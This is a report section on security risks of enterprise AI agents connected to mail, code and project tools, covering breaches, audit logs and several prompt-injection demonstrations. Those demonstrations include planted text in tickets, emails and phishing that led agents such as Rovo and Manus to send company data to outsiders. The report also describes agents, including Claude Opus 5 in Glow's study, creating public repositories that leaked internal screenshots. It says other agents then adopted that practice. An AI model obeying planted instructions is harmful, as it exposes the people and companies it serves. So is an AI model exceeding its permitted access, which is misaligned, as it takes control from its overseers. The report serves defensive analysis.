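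*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a 2026 public contest with a more reassuring result. Irarrázaval invited anyone to email an agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The agent had a short set of security rules and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

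The contest was easier for the agent than real office work would be. The rules named the file and told the agent never to reveal its contents, whereas an office agent has to use confidential mail and judge who may see it. By about the 500th email, the agent had noted in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval also found that obvious attacks made the agent more suspicious of other messages in the same batch, so he changed the set-up to make it start fresh with each email. Even so, 6,000 failed attacks are hard to reconcile with the idea that any stranger can take over any mail agent at will.

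In October 2026, the research group Salt Labs found that an attacker could have bypassed the safeguards of Manus, a popular general-purpose agent, and hacked it with a single email, according to *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

Criminals have started to try this as well. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The $88,000 invoices that Trent describes also contained such instructions, invisible to the human recipient. These emails show what the senders hoped for, but not that any agent obeyed. Adding hidden text to an email that a fraudster already plans to send takes almost no effort, so even a very low success rate could make it worthwhile.

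### A connector that copied outgoing mail

In September 2025, the security company Koi found a connector that stole email without any planted instructions. The connector, postmark-mcp, used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, to let an agent send messages through the email delivery service Postmark. Someone unconnected with Postmark had copied the company's code and published it on npm under the same name.

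The first fifteen versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside server. Postmark said it was not involved and had never published its connector on npm.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, but called this guesswork. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the package was removed at just over 1,643, and dates the malicious version to 17 September. If both download figures are right, most of the downloads came within about a week. One developer may download a package several times, so the number of victims could be far below 300.

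The stolen messages could include invoices, internal memos and password reset links. Companies use services like Postmark to send automatic messages to their customers, so a stolen reset link might have given the attacker access to a customer's account rather than an employee's. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed could keep stealing mail until someone uninstalled them.

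As with a stolen token, a model that better resisted prompt injection would not have helped. The connector did not need permission to read a mailbox, because every email the agent wrote passed through it. A company that lets an agent only send email therefore still trusts the connector's maker with the contents of those messages.

### A stolen mailbox compared with a steered agent

The Drift attackers used stolen tokens to open some mailboxes. An attacker who copies messages this way still has them after the company cancels the token. An attacker who steers the agent instead may see many of the same messages. Either way, the company has to replace secrets and warn the people it corresponds with.

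A second login check may stop someone with a stolen password, but an agent steered by an attacker has already passed it. Taler writes that in SearchLeak, the attacker effectively inherited the victim's access to the organisation's data without ever logging in. That access included shared files and calendars as well as mail, so it could expose more than a stolen mailbox would.

An attacker can also use the agent to search the mailbox. Most email is routine, and an attacker who has copied 100,000 messages still has to find the few that matter. The agent can find them from a plain description and combine them with a calendar entry or a spreadsheet. This advantage is shrinking, because an attacker with a full copy can now search it privately with a language model. But copying the mailbox means getting all of it out first, while an attacker steering the agent only needs it to send the answer.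 In Varonis's SearchLeak demonstration, the stolen data was one email's subject line, which contained a security code.

For many purposes, a stolen copy of a mailbox is more useful to an attacker than control of an agent that can read it. An attacker with the copy can read every message, check one against another and return months later with new questions. An attacker steering an agent sees only what the agent returns, and loses access when the vendor fixes the flaw. A spy who wants to understand a company over several years would probably prefer the copy, but a fraudster who needs one login code would do just as well with the agent.

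If an attacker has copied a mailbox, the company can treat every message in it as lost. The loss is harder to determine when an attacker has steered an agent, because it may be a single line or a long series of answers drawn from several systems. To find out which, the company needs records of what the agent read and where its output went, not just of who opened the mailbox.

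## What access to project tools and roadmaps gives an attacker

Project tools record a company's current work and what it plans to do next, when, and for which customers. An attacker who compromises an agent connected to these tools can learn about unreleased products, find unfixed defects and see who maintains each system. If the agent can also edit entries in the tools, the attacker can influence what employees and other agents work on.

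### What the tools contain

An issue tracker, such as Atlassian's Jira, is a database of issues, often called tickets. Each usually has an owner, a priority, a deadline and a discussion. Planning boards arrange this work by date, and a roadmap sets out what the company expects to release over the coming months or years. Internal wikis, such as Atlassian's Confluence, hold designs, meeting notes and instructions for running systems. Team chat, often on Slack, contains informal discussion of the work and any files people attach.

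Promises to customers can appear in any of these tools. If a salesperson wins a contract by promising a feature for June, an engineer may get a ticket with the customer's name and the date on it.

Agents need access to much of this information to be useful. Asana, which makes a planning tool, suggests that users of its connector ask for the status of a quarterly planning project or list the sections of a product launch. The connector can also create and manage tasks and projects.

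An assistant built into a project tracker may have access to much more than the tracker. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, Confluence and the code host Bitbucket, as well as connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026). Atlassian's catalogue of connectors covers more than 50 platforms.

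### Who could use the information, and for how long

| Information | Who could use it | When it loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and unannounced products | A competitor or a trader | When the company announces them |
| Unpublished revenue figures | A trader | When the company reports its results |
| Promises to a customer | A competitor for that customer's business | When the customer signs or renews the contract |
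| Unfixed security flaws | An intruder or an extortionist | When customers install the fix |
| Who is responsible for what | A later intruder | Gradually, as people change jobs |
| Personal data and embarrassing remarks | An extortionist | Often not for years |

A competitor that learns of a launch six months ahead can bring forward its own launch or prepare a price cut, but it can do much less with a week's notice. Using a stolen plan is legally risky, so an established company might refuse even a useful one.

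A trader can act on stolen project information within minutes. Few tickets would move a share price, but news that an important product will be a year late might.

Roadmaps go out of date as companies delay or cancel products, so a copy stolen in January may be wrong by June. Control of the agent may therefore be worth more to an attacker than a stolen copy of the roadmap, because continued access shows each change. The reverse is often true of a mailbox.

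A ticket about a security flaw may explain where the flaw is and how to trigger it, and the intruders at F5 took such information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. Attackers can use such details quickly. In October 2026, attempts to exploit a flaw in Atlassian's Data Center software began within two hours of the details becoming public, according to The Hacker News' *Atlassian Data Center Flaw Draws Exploitation Attempts Within Two Hours* (2026). Someone who reads about a flaw in a private ticket may have days or weeks to exploit it before customers can get a fix. But most tickets concern ordinary bugs, which are of little use to an attacker.

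Project tools show who is responsible for what, which can help an attacker enter other systems. A request for access is more convincing if it goes to the right administrator and mentions their current project. Tickets and chats can also contain secrets, including passwords that customers send in support cases.

### The theft of Disney's Slack messages

In 2024, a thief copied a large part of Disney's internal Slack. The case shows how much information one employee's access to team chat can expose, although the thief did not use or compromise an enterprise agent.

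*Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2025) describes how Ryan Kramer posted a program online in early 2024 that was supposed to create AI art but contained malware. A Disney employee downloaded it, which gave Kramer access to the employee's personal computer and to an online account where the employee stored passwords, including work ones. In May, Kramer used the employee's Slack account to download about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. In July, he threatened to publish it. The employee did not respond, and on 12 July Kramer released the files along with the employee's bank and medical information.

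The leaked Disney files examined by The Wall Street Journal included discussions of advertising campaigns, studio technology and job candidates, according to Fox Business' *Internal Disney communications leaked online after hack*. The Star's *Leaked Disney data reveals financial and strategy secrets, WSJ reports* (2024), which summarises the Journal's findings, says they also contained computer code, details of unreleased projects, park pricing offers and what appeared to be logins for some of Disney's cloud systems. Other files held cruise staff's passport numbers and visa details, and some passengers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

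One leaked spreadsheet showed that Genie+, a premium park pass, brought in $724 million in pretax revenue at Walt Disney World between October 2021 and June 2024, according to Fox Business' *Disney leak included personal information for some cruise line workers*. Others put revenue from the streaming service Disney+ at more than $2.4 billion in a single quarter. A trader might have wanted these figures because Disney does not normally share them with investors. But The Media Leader's *Disney data leak exposes sensitive information, financial insights* cautions that they were not official and might not match the final results.

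The Justice Department and the press report the same amount of data but differ on who took it. Fortune (2024) described NullBulge, the name under which the files appeared, as a new hacktivist group. Prosecutors said the group was fake and that Kramer was posing as a member. NullBulge's leak allegedly covered almost 10,000 channels, while prosecutors said only "thousands". The Star reports more than 44 million messages and The Media Leader over 4 million, although both rely on the Journal. The Justice Department gives no number that would settle the difference.

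Kramer did not need an administrator's account to copy all this. An agent using that employee's delegated identity could have accessed the same channels if its connector covered all of Slack.

The harm to Disney is much less clear than the size of the theft. Disney said in August 2024 that it expected no material effect on its operations or finances, but Fortune reported in September that Disney planned to move to a different chat platform. Kramer later received a 15-month prison sentence, according to MyNewsLA. None of these accounts identifies a competitor or trader who profited from the files.

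Public estimates of losses from stolen roadmaps are rare, partly because the losses are hard to measure. If a company loses a contract after a theft, it may not know whether the winner had seen its plans or made a better offer. A competitor that used the plans would hide it, and the victim has little reason to publish an estimate. The table above is therefore based mostly on reasoning about who would want the information, with little evidence of what anyone has earned from it.

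### Unreleased features in public screenshots

Coding agents have also exposed product plans by accident. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that agents had publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of companies affected at 343. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports over 300 organisations, including a manufacturer and a travel company, so not all were technology firms in the usual sense.

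In the cases Glow investigated, developers had asked agents to show that a visual change worked. The agents could not attach screenshots to a private code review, so they put them in a public repository where the reviewer could open them. No attacker had planted instructions or stolen a token. Glow reproduced this behaviour with Claude Opus 5, which reasoned that reviewers could not see images in the private repository and created a public one for the images.

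In the most complete leak, a software vendor's agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. A competitor could have followed the vendor's product plans without breaking into anything. At other organisations, the images included customers' billing records and a financial firm's screen for withdrawing a named client's money.

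In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. Glow sells security software, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. It found that outsiders could have downloaded the images, but did not establish how many did or what they used them for.

### Asana's connector fault

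A fault in a connector can expose one company's plans to another. Asana released its connector on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at other companies. The data could include projects, teams and tasks, according to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers. Asana said the fault did not result from a hack, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

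The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana took the connector offline when it found the bug and told customers on 16 June. The connector was working again on 17 June, according to a copy of Asana's status notice in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

Asana also asked customers to check what they had recently accessed through the connector and delete anything that belonged to someone else. A company could therefore have received a competitor's plans without asking for them, for example in an agent's summary. Its own security measures could not have stopped its plans from reaching a competitor in the same way, because the fault was in Asana's code.

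### Demonstrations against tracker assistants

Trackers often accept text from outsiders, because customers use them to report problems. Willison (2025) described a demonstration against Atlassian's connector in which text in an outsider's ticket led an agent to copy internal data into that ticket. The agent could also alter data inside the company's system. He saw the same three conditions for data theft that he had found elsewhere, and recommended blocking the routes by which data could leave.

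On 7 August 2026, the security company Varonis published a demonstration of an attack on Rovo that it named RovoBlast. If an employee clicked a link, an attacker could make Rovo retrieve company data and send it to a public website without the employee seeing a warning.

Mascellino reports that Varonis called Rovo's safeguards against untrusted instructions "almost non-existent" and said one click was usually enough. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

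PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates another attack, in which planted instructions led Rovo to send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an outsider without anyone clicking anything. The attack also bypassed a setting that lets organisations restrict Rovo's web searches.

A company cannot remove Rovo completely from its Atlassian tools, so Varonis recommends limiting what the assistant can read and keeping legal, HR, finance and incident response material away from it. Midnight Blizzard's search of Microsoft's email shows why incident response material should be excluded.

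### What an attacker can change

An attacker who can edit a tracker can delay the repair of a flaw by lowering its priority. Closing the ticket may work better, because engineers may believe the flaw has been fixed. The attacker could also move a deadline or assign a task to someone who has left the company. These changes require no access to the code, and each looks like an employee's routine edit.

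However, trackers commonly keep a history of changes and notify the people following a ticket. An engineer who has spent a week on a serious flaw will probably notice if its ticket is closed. The attacker is more likely to go unnoticed with an old ticket that nobody is watching, or in a company where agents routinely sort and close tickets.

An attacker can also plant text for other agents to read. *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work* (Dotson, October 2026) describes the company's preparations for people and agents to work side by side. When several agents use one tracker, an instruction that a compromised agent writes in a ticket may reach agents that the attacker could not contact directly. The instruction comes from an account inside the company, so a filter that blocks only outsiders' text will let it through. A model that resists planted instructions may still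 accept a false statement in a ticket, such as a claim that the security team has approved a change, because it has no easy way to check.

A bad practice can spread quickly among agents. Within a week of the first public screenshots, more than a dozen agents at the software vendor that Glow studied had saved the method as a standing instruction for every development ticket. No attacker was trying to spread it, and Glow does not explain how it passed from one agent to the next.

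There is much less public evidence of attackers altering trackers than of attackers stealing data. The demonstration Willison described shows that an outsider could change internal records through an agent, but no public case involves a company leaving a flaw unfixed because an attacker had used an agent to close the ticket. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since a wrongly closed ticket usually looks like a colleague's mistake.

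## What the combination of accesses adds

An agent that can read a company's code, email and project tools is more useful to an attacker than three agents that can each read one of them. The attacker can fill gaps in what one system reveals with facts from the others, search all the systems at once, and use secrets found in one to get into another.

### Facts that complete each other

Suppose a company secretly plans to buy a competitor and gives the plan the code name Heron. The planning tool lists tasks for Heron with a deadline in March but never names the competitor. A repository contains a new program that converts customer records from the competitor's format, with no explanation of why. In an email, a lawyer discusses a price per share for "the target". An attacker who reads all three learns which company the buyer wants, roughly what it will pay and when, and could trade in the competitor's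 shares, whereas the tasks alone show only that something will happen in March.

Code names work because few employees can see every part of a plan. An agent with access to the project tasks, the repository and email removes this protection. The administrator who approves that access may consider each connector separately and see nothing wrong.

Access to both project tools and email can also help an attacker exploit a security flaw. A ticket may describe the flaw, while emails show which customers have put off installing the fix. An intruder who has only the ticket must guess which customers to attack.

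There is little direct evidence of attackers combining information in this way, because public accounts of breaches mostly list what the attackers took and seldom what they worked out from it. An agent's actions can also combine, as in Willison's three conditions for data theft, and the evidence for this is slightly better. One scenario in Goel's small GPT-5.1 experiment tested a chain of steps in which build scripts leaked secrets. Without defences, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs.

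### One search across every system

Companies connect agents to several systems partly so that employees can search them all at once. An employee who asks why a launch is late may get an answer drawn from a ticket, a supplier's email and a recent code change. An intruder who controls the agent can do the same instead of searching each tool separately.

An attacker can gain the combined access of an AI assistant by stealing a login to it. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reports that Anthropic began locking people out of their Claude accounts in August 2026 after infostealers, programs that copy passwords and login sessions from a victim's computer, compromised their sessions. The intruder's access depends on what the account's owner has connected. An account with no connectors may expose only past conversations, but one with access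 to mail and code might let the intruder search both in one place.

### Secrets that open the next system

Onward movement means using what was found in one system to enter another. An administrator can check an agent's permissions to see which systems it can reach, but not where an attacker could go from there. For example, an attacker who reads a ticket containing the password to a payroll database may be able to open the database, even though the agent has no connector for it.

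Access to both chat and code also helps an attacker when an employee has pasted a database password into a chat without naming the database, because a file in a repository may give the database's address.

Attackers already use secrets from code in this way. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications, which are programs that a company has authorised to use its services. With those secrets, the attackers could act as the application inside the company's systems. They used AI agents both to search and to carry out their activity after getting in. Because these agents were the attackers' own, the case is evidence of how useful secrets in code are to attackers, but it doesn't show what a compromised enterprise agent can do.

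An agent can sometimes affect a system it cannot access directly, even without finding credentials for it. Goel gives the example of a development agent that runs in a closed-off environment but can start automated build jobs. Those jobs run with wider permissions than the agent and may have the credentials for the company's live service. Someone who controls the agent may therefore be able to change the live service, even though the agent cannot log in to it.

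### Comparing the reach of two agents

A rough way to compare two agents is to count what each can read. For this purpose, an agent's reach is everything that at least one of its connectors can open, with each item counted once. For an agent connected to code, mail and planning tools, the count is the total number of repositories, mailboxes and project spaces (the areas that teams have in a planning tool).

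In this invented example, an engineer has an agent with delegated identity, and the engineer's company also runs a shared agent with its own identity.

| What the agent can read | Engineer's delegated agent | Shared agent | Shared agent's reach as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Mailboxes | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Project spaces | 3 | 50 | about 17 |
| Total | 24 | 750 | about 31 |

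The total counts an abandoned test repository the same as the chief executive's mailbox. If most of the company's confidential material is in its email, the multiple of 300 for mailboxes is a better guide to the difference than the overall multiple of 31.

Counting the items also misses the effect of combining them. The engineer's agent can pair an item from one system with an item from another in 83 ways, while the shared agent can do so in 155,000 ways. The items in most of these pairs are unrelated, so the shared agent is far less than 1,900 times as dangerous. But the opportunities to complete a fact by combining items, as in the Heron example, grow much faster than the number of items.

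The count covers only read access, so it would not change if the company also let the shared agent send email or edit code, although either permission could make a compromise much worse. It also excludes systems that an attacker could enter with secrets found in the material. One forgotten administrator password among the engineer's 24 items could matter more than hundreds of additional repositories.

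How much of the agent's access an attacker can use also depends on how they gained control. Some shared agents check what the person asking is allowed to see, so an attacker who has stolen a junior employee's login would get only those of the 750 items that the employee can see. An attacker who has stolen the agent's own tokens can bypass the check and read all of them.

The gap between the two agents narrows when one supplier holds many employees' tokens. If 300 employees each have a delegated agent from the same supplier, a thief who steals the supplier's entire token store could read nearly everything the shared agent can. In the Drift breach, the store held tokens for hundreds of companies.

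### The Drift breach

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought the chatbot company Drift in 2024. Businesses put Drift's AI chat agent on their websites to talk to potential customers. They typically connected it to systems that track their dealings with customers, according to The Record. One was Salesforce, a widely used service for storing sales and support records. Drift held the access tokens for these connections.

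The breach began in Salesloft's GitHub account, months before the thefts. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to the account from March to June 2025. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. Google's incident response firm Mandiant, which investigated for the company, found that the attackers had used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to look for secrets. They took code and the secrets stored in program settings. In early September, it was still unknown how they had entered the account, according to The Hacker News (2025).

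The attackers then entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took Drift's customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft does not say which credential let them in, but a likely candidate is one of the secrets the attackers had just spent months collecting from its code. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that with one token stolen from Salesloft, the attackers could then get the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

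The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce records. The attackers then searched the stolen sales and support records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attackers mainly wanted credentials.

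On 9 August, the attackers also used stolen tokens to open a very small number of mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. They could open only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Google published this finding on 28 August and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. Until then, Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe.

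Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped, according to CyberScoop. The stolen tokens were valid, so the attackers got in without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's own software or in Google Workspace.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number of victims probably lies between Google's figure and the 22 confirmed cases, but the public record does not show where.

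### What one Drift customer lost

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, published an unusually detailed account of how its data was stolen. The attackers entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days finding out how much data there was and how the company handled support requests. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare could reconstruct it from the remaining logs.

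The stolen text included customers' contact details and their correspondence with Cloudflare's support staff, but not attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send secrets, but they sometimes paste in a key or a log file that contains one. Cloudflare searched the text for its own access tokens and found 104. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Stored secrets can spread a breach well beyond the first company attacked. These 104 tokens gave access to the accounts of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift. The attackers had gone from Salesloft's code to Drift's cloud environment, and from there to Cloudflare's support records. Other victims reported similar losses. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, mentions passwords, keys and details of how customers had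 set up their systems.

### Whether the stolen secrets opened anything else

In late August 2025, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen secrets in the cases it was investigating, according to CyberScoop. That was only days after the thefts ended, so it is weak evidence about later use. A thief can also sell secrets or keep them until the victim is paying less attention.

On 9 August, three days before the attackers entered Cloudflare's support records, they tried a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer, but it was not valid. Cloudflare does not know where they got it, but suggests it could have come from another Drift victim. If so, the attackers were already testing stolen secrets a day after the thefts began.

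A larger case followed in November 2025, when Salesforce found unusual activity in applications made by Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce customer environments that the attackers might have reached, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*. Gainsight had also been a victim of the Drift breach. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) quotes executive Denis Calderone comparing the sequence to a Russian nesting doll, with the Salesloft breach exposing Gainsight and Gainsight exposing its customers.

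TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* also traces the attack to the Drift thefts. This is plausible, since Google thought the same criminal group or its associates were probably responsible. But when CyberScoop reported the breach, Gainsight had not said how the attackers might have obtained its customers' tokens. Criminals who specialise in Salesforce connections could have attacked both suppliers without using anything from the first breach in the second.

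In June 2026, attackers repeated much of the Drift pattern at Klue, another software supplier. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), someone used an old, previously stolen GitHub token to insert code into the service that connected Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected the customers' Salesforce tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut off the access that morning. The security firm CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

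### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems, and that the attack had started at Context.ai, a small AI company. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents helped users write documents and build presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

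An attacker later broke into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably stole some users' tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there, the attacker entered an internal environment and read customers' environment variables. These are settings a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys.

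Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value later. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to this breach. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

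Early accounts disagree about when the attack began. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated it to June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the office suite, which would have given the attacker about 22 months. On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected the start to about February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Context.ai said on 19 April that the intrusion into its cloud environment happened in March. Vercel gives no starting date. The evidence for the February infection therefore comes from other reports rather than from either company's bulletin.

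Context.ai had detected the March intrusion, stopped it and closed the environment. It learned only in April, from information Vercel supplied, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens. By then the product had shut down, but the stolen tokens worked without it. Google accepted them because the employee's approval was still in force.

It is unclear exactly how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into the Vercel account. Trend Micro lists several possibilities, including a shared login and credentials found in email or documents. Only some of these would involve using a stored secret to reach another system. The attacker did then collect secrets that could open other systems. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials there.

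At least one of these secrets may have spread before Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. A customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key and that he had stored the key only at Vercel. This is one person's account, and nobody has publicly explained how the key got from Vercel to wherever OpenAI found it.

The attack could have done much wider damage if the attacker had also altered the software packages Vercel publishes, because many developers build them into their own programs. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and reported that the attacker had compromised none of them.

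### Stolen tokens and steered agents

The Drift and Vercel breaches both depended on stolen tokens, not on steering a model. The Drift breach is weak evidence about AI itself, because an ordinary chat window that passed visitors' details to a sales team might have needed the same Salesforce connection, and a thief could have misused its token in the same way. At Klue, the attacker took tokens from a service that linked business software, and nothing in Klue's account of the theft depends on an AI agent.

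The Vercel breach has more to do with agents, because Context.ai offered agents that could act in a user's other applications. A program that only makes presentations has little reason to ask for broad access to someone's work account. The more tasks people want an agent to do, the more permissions they have to grant, and "Allow All" is the quickest way to grant them. When one employee tried a new tool, an outside company got access that Vercel's managers might never have approved.

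The two cases are good evidence for onward movement. In each, an intruder who started at a supplier obtained secrets belonging to the customers of a different company. The cases are much weaker evidence for the other two effects of combining access. The Drift attackers mainly took sales and support records, and took email in only a few cases. The Vercel attacker controlled an employee's Google account, but Vercel has not said whether the attacker searched the mail and documents in it or combined them with anything else.

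The evidence that an attacker can steer an agent from one service into several others comes from researchers. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a demonstration presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, in which a single request to summarise an inbox led Anthropic's browser agent to leak the user's email, share files and give the researchers control of three other accounts, including Slack. The agent worked in a browser where the user was already logged in to these services.

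## What audit trails record and what they miss

An audit trail records who or what took which action, on which data, when and on whose behalf. After a compromise, a company needs one to find out what the attacker read, changed and sent. An enterprise agent's audit trail is usually scattered, because each request passes through several services, often from different suppliers, and each logs only the part it handles.

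### One request in four kinds of log

Suppose again that an employee, Dana, asks an agent, Clerk, to summarise a project's open issues and email the summary to the team. This time, text planted in one of the issues leads Clerk to open a confidential page in another project and email part of it to an outsider. Clerk works under Dana's delegated identity. The entries below are invented.

| Where the entry is | What it contains | What the company may be unable to answer without it |
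|---|---|---|
| Sign-in service | 3 March: Dana authorised Clerk to read projects and send mail | Who gave the agent its access, and when |
| Clerk's own software | 9 June, 10:02: Dana asked for a summary of project Alder, to go to the team | Whether Dana asked for what followed |
| Model provider | 10:02: request from Clerk's supplier, with the model version and the amount of text | Which model handled the request |
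| Project tool | 10:02: Dana read 42 issues in Alder. 10:03: Dana read the page "Prices" in project Birch | Which data the agent read |
| Mail service | 10:04: Dana sent one message to the team and one to an outside address | Where the data went |

With all these entries, an investigator can compare what Dana asked for with what Clerk did. Dana asked only about Alder, so the page from Birch and the message to the outsider need an explanation. Without the log from Clerk's own software, the remaining entries suggest that Dana looked up the prices and leaked them.

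Even the full set does not identify the issue that contained the planted text. To identify the issue, the investigator needs the text the model received, which Clerk's supplier or the model provider may have kept. The provider's entry adds little in this example, but it would matter more if the supplier had lost its records or an attacker had altered them.

A thief with a stolen token connects directly to the project tool and the mailbox, so Clerk's software and the model provider have no record of it. A read in the project tool's log with no matching request in the agent's log is therefore a useful clue, but only a company that holds both logs can notice it. The network address of whoever used the token is another clue, though GitHub's log shows it only if that option is turned on, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*.

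An investigator has to match entries from different logs. This is easy if the entries share an identifier for the agent's session. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by time, which proves little if the agent's user was also using the project tool at that time.

Sign-in logs tend to record the least. Google's login log records only logins, according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*, while a separate log records which outside applications employees authorise and use. An agent that has held its token since March may not need to log in again before a theft in June. Atlassian logs the first employee who authorises its connector through OAuth, but not those who authorise it later. A company that used this log to list everyone with a connected agent would find only one of them.

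### Whose name is on the action

In the invented log, the project tool and the mail service record Dana as the person who acted. Some real products do the same. Google's Workspace Studio is a tool for building agents, which run automated tasks called flows. When a flow acts in a Google service, that service's log records the flow's owner as the actor, according to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*. Studio separately logs when each flow ran and which steps it completed, so an administrator can compare the two logs.

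In August 2026, Google began including a Workspace Studio flow's identifier and owner in audit log entries for actions such as editing a file or sending an email. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), this applies only to newly created flows at launch, and support for existing flows will come later.

Administrators can also choose whether other people, such as the recipient of an email, see a flow's actions under the flow's name or its owner's, as Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* explains. Google says that the audit log identifies both the flow and its owner under either option.

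GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, acts under its own name. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify its session and name the person who started it. Code changes by the version that runs on GitHub's servers also link to the session's log, a feature GitHub announced in March 2026 in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. An investigator who finds a suspicious change can follow the link to see what the agent was doing at the time.

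An agent from another supplier may still appear on GitHub as the employee whose token it uses. But GitHub administrators can find every event performed with a particular token, so a company that gives each agent its own token can tell them apart.

The reverse problem arises when an agent uses its own identity. Atlassian's log of its connector normally records the employee behind each call. If the agent connects with a shared token, however, the log may record only the account that owns the token. The company then knows that the agent opened a page but not which employee asked it to.

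Microsoft says its audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot includes the user as well as the agent's name and identifier, which avoids both problems. Giving agents separate identities, a common remedy, can also avoid them if the log names the employee too.

Even a log with both names does not show whether the employee or an attacker's planted text caused the action. Microsoft's record has a field that shows whether Microsoft detected planted instructions in each file or email the assistant opened. This could lead an investigator straight to the source of an attack. But a successful attack has probably evaded this kind of detection, so a negative value is weak evidence that the file or email was harmless.

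Google's log can also show that a user approved an agent's action. In Dana's case, a logged approval would prove that Dana clicked a button, but not that Dana noticed the outside address.

### Records without the words

Many logs contain metadata about an exchange but not its text. Microsoft's Copilot record gives the time, the user, the files the assistant opened and an identifier for each message, but not what the user asked or what Copilot answered. The audit log for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio likewise holds only an identifier for the conversation. Microsoft offers a separate product that attempts to retrieve the text.

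Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately left prompt text out of the logs for privacy and security. Investigators can get prompts through Microsoft's tool for legal and compliance inquiries, but only if the text still exists. Companies can set retention policies that prevent Copilot Studio from keeping it.

Google keeps a similar log of how employees use Gemini, its AI assistant. *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, the application, the kind of action and the device, but none for the prompt or the answer. Google says the list is not exhaustive.

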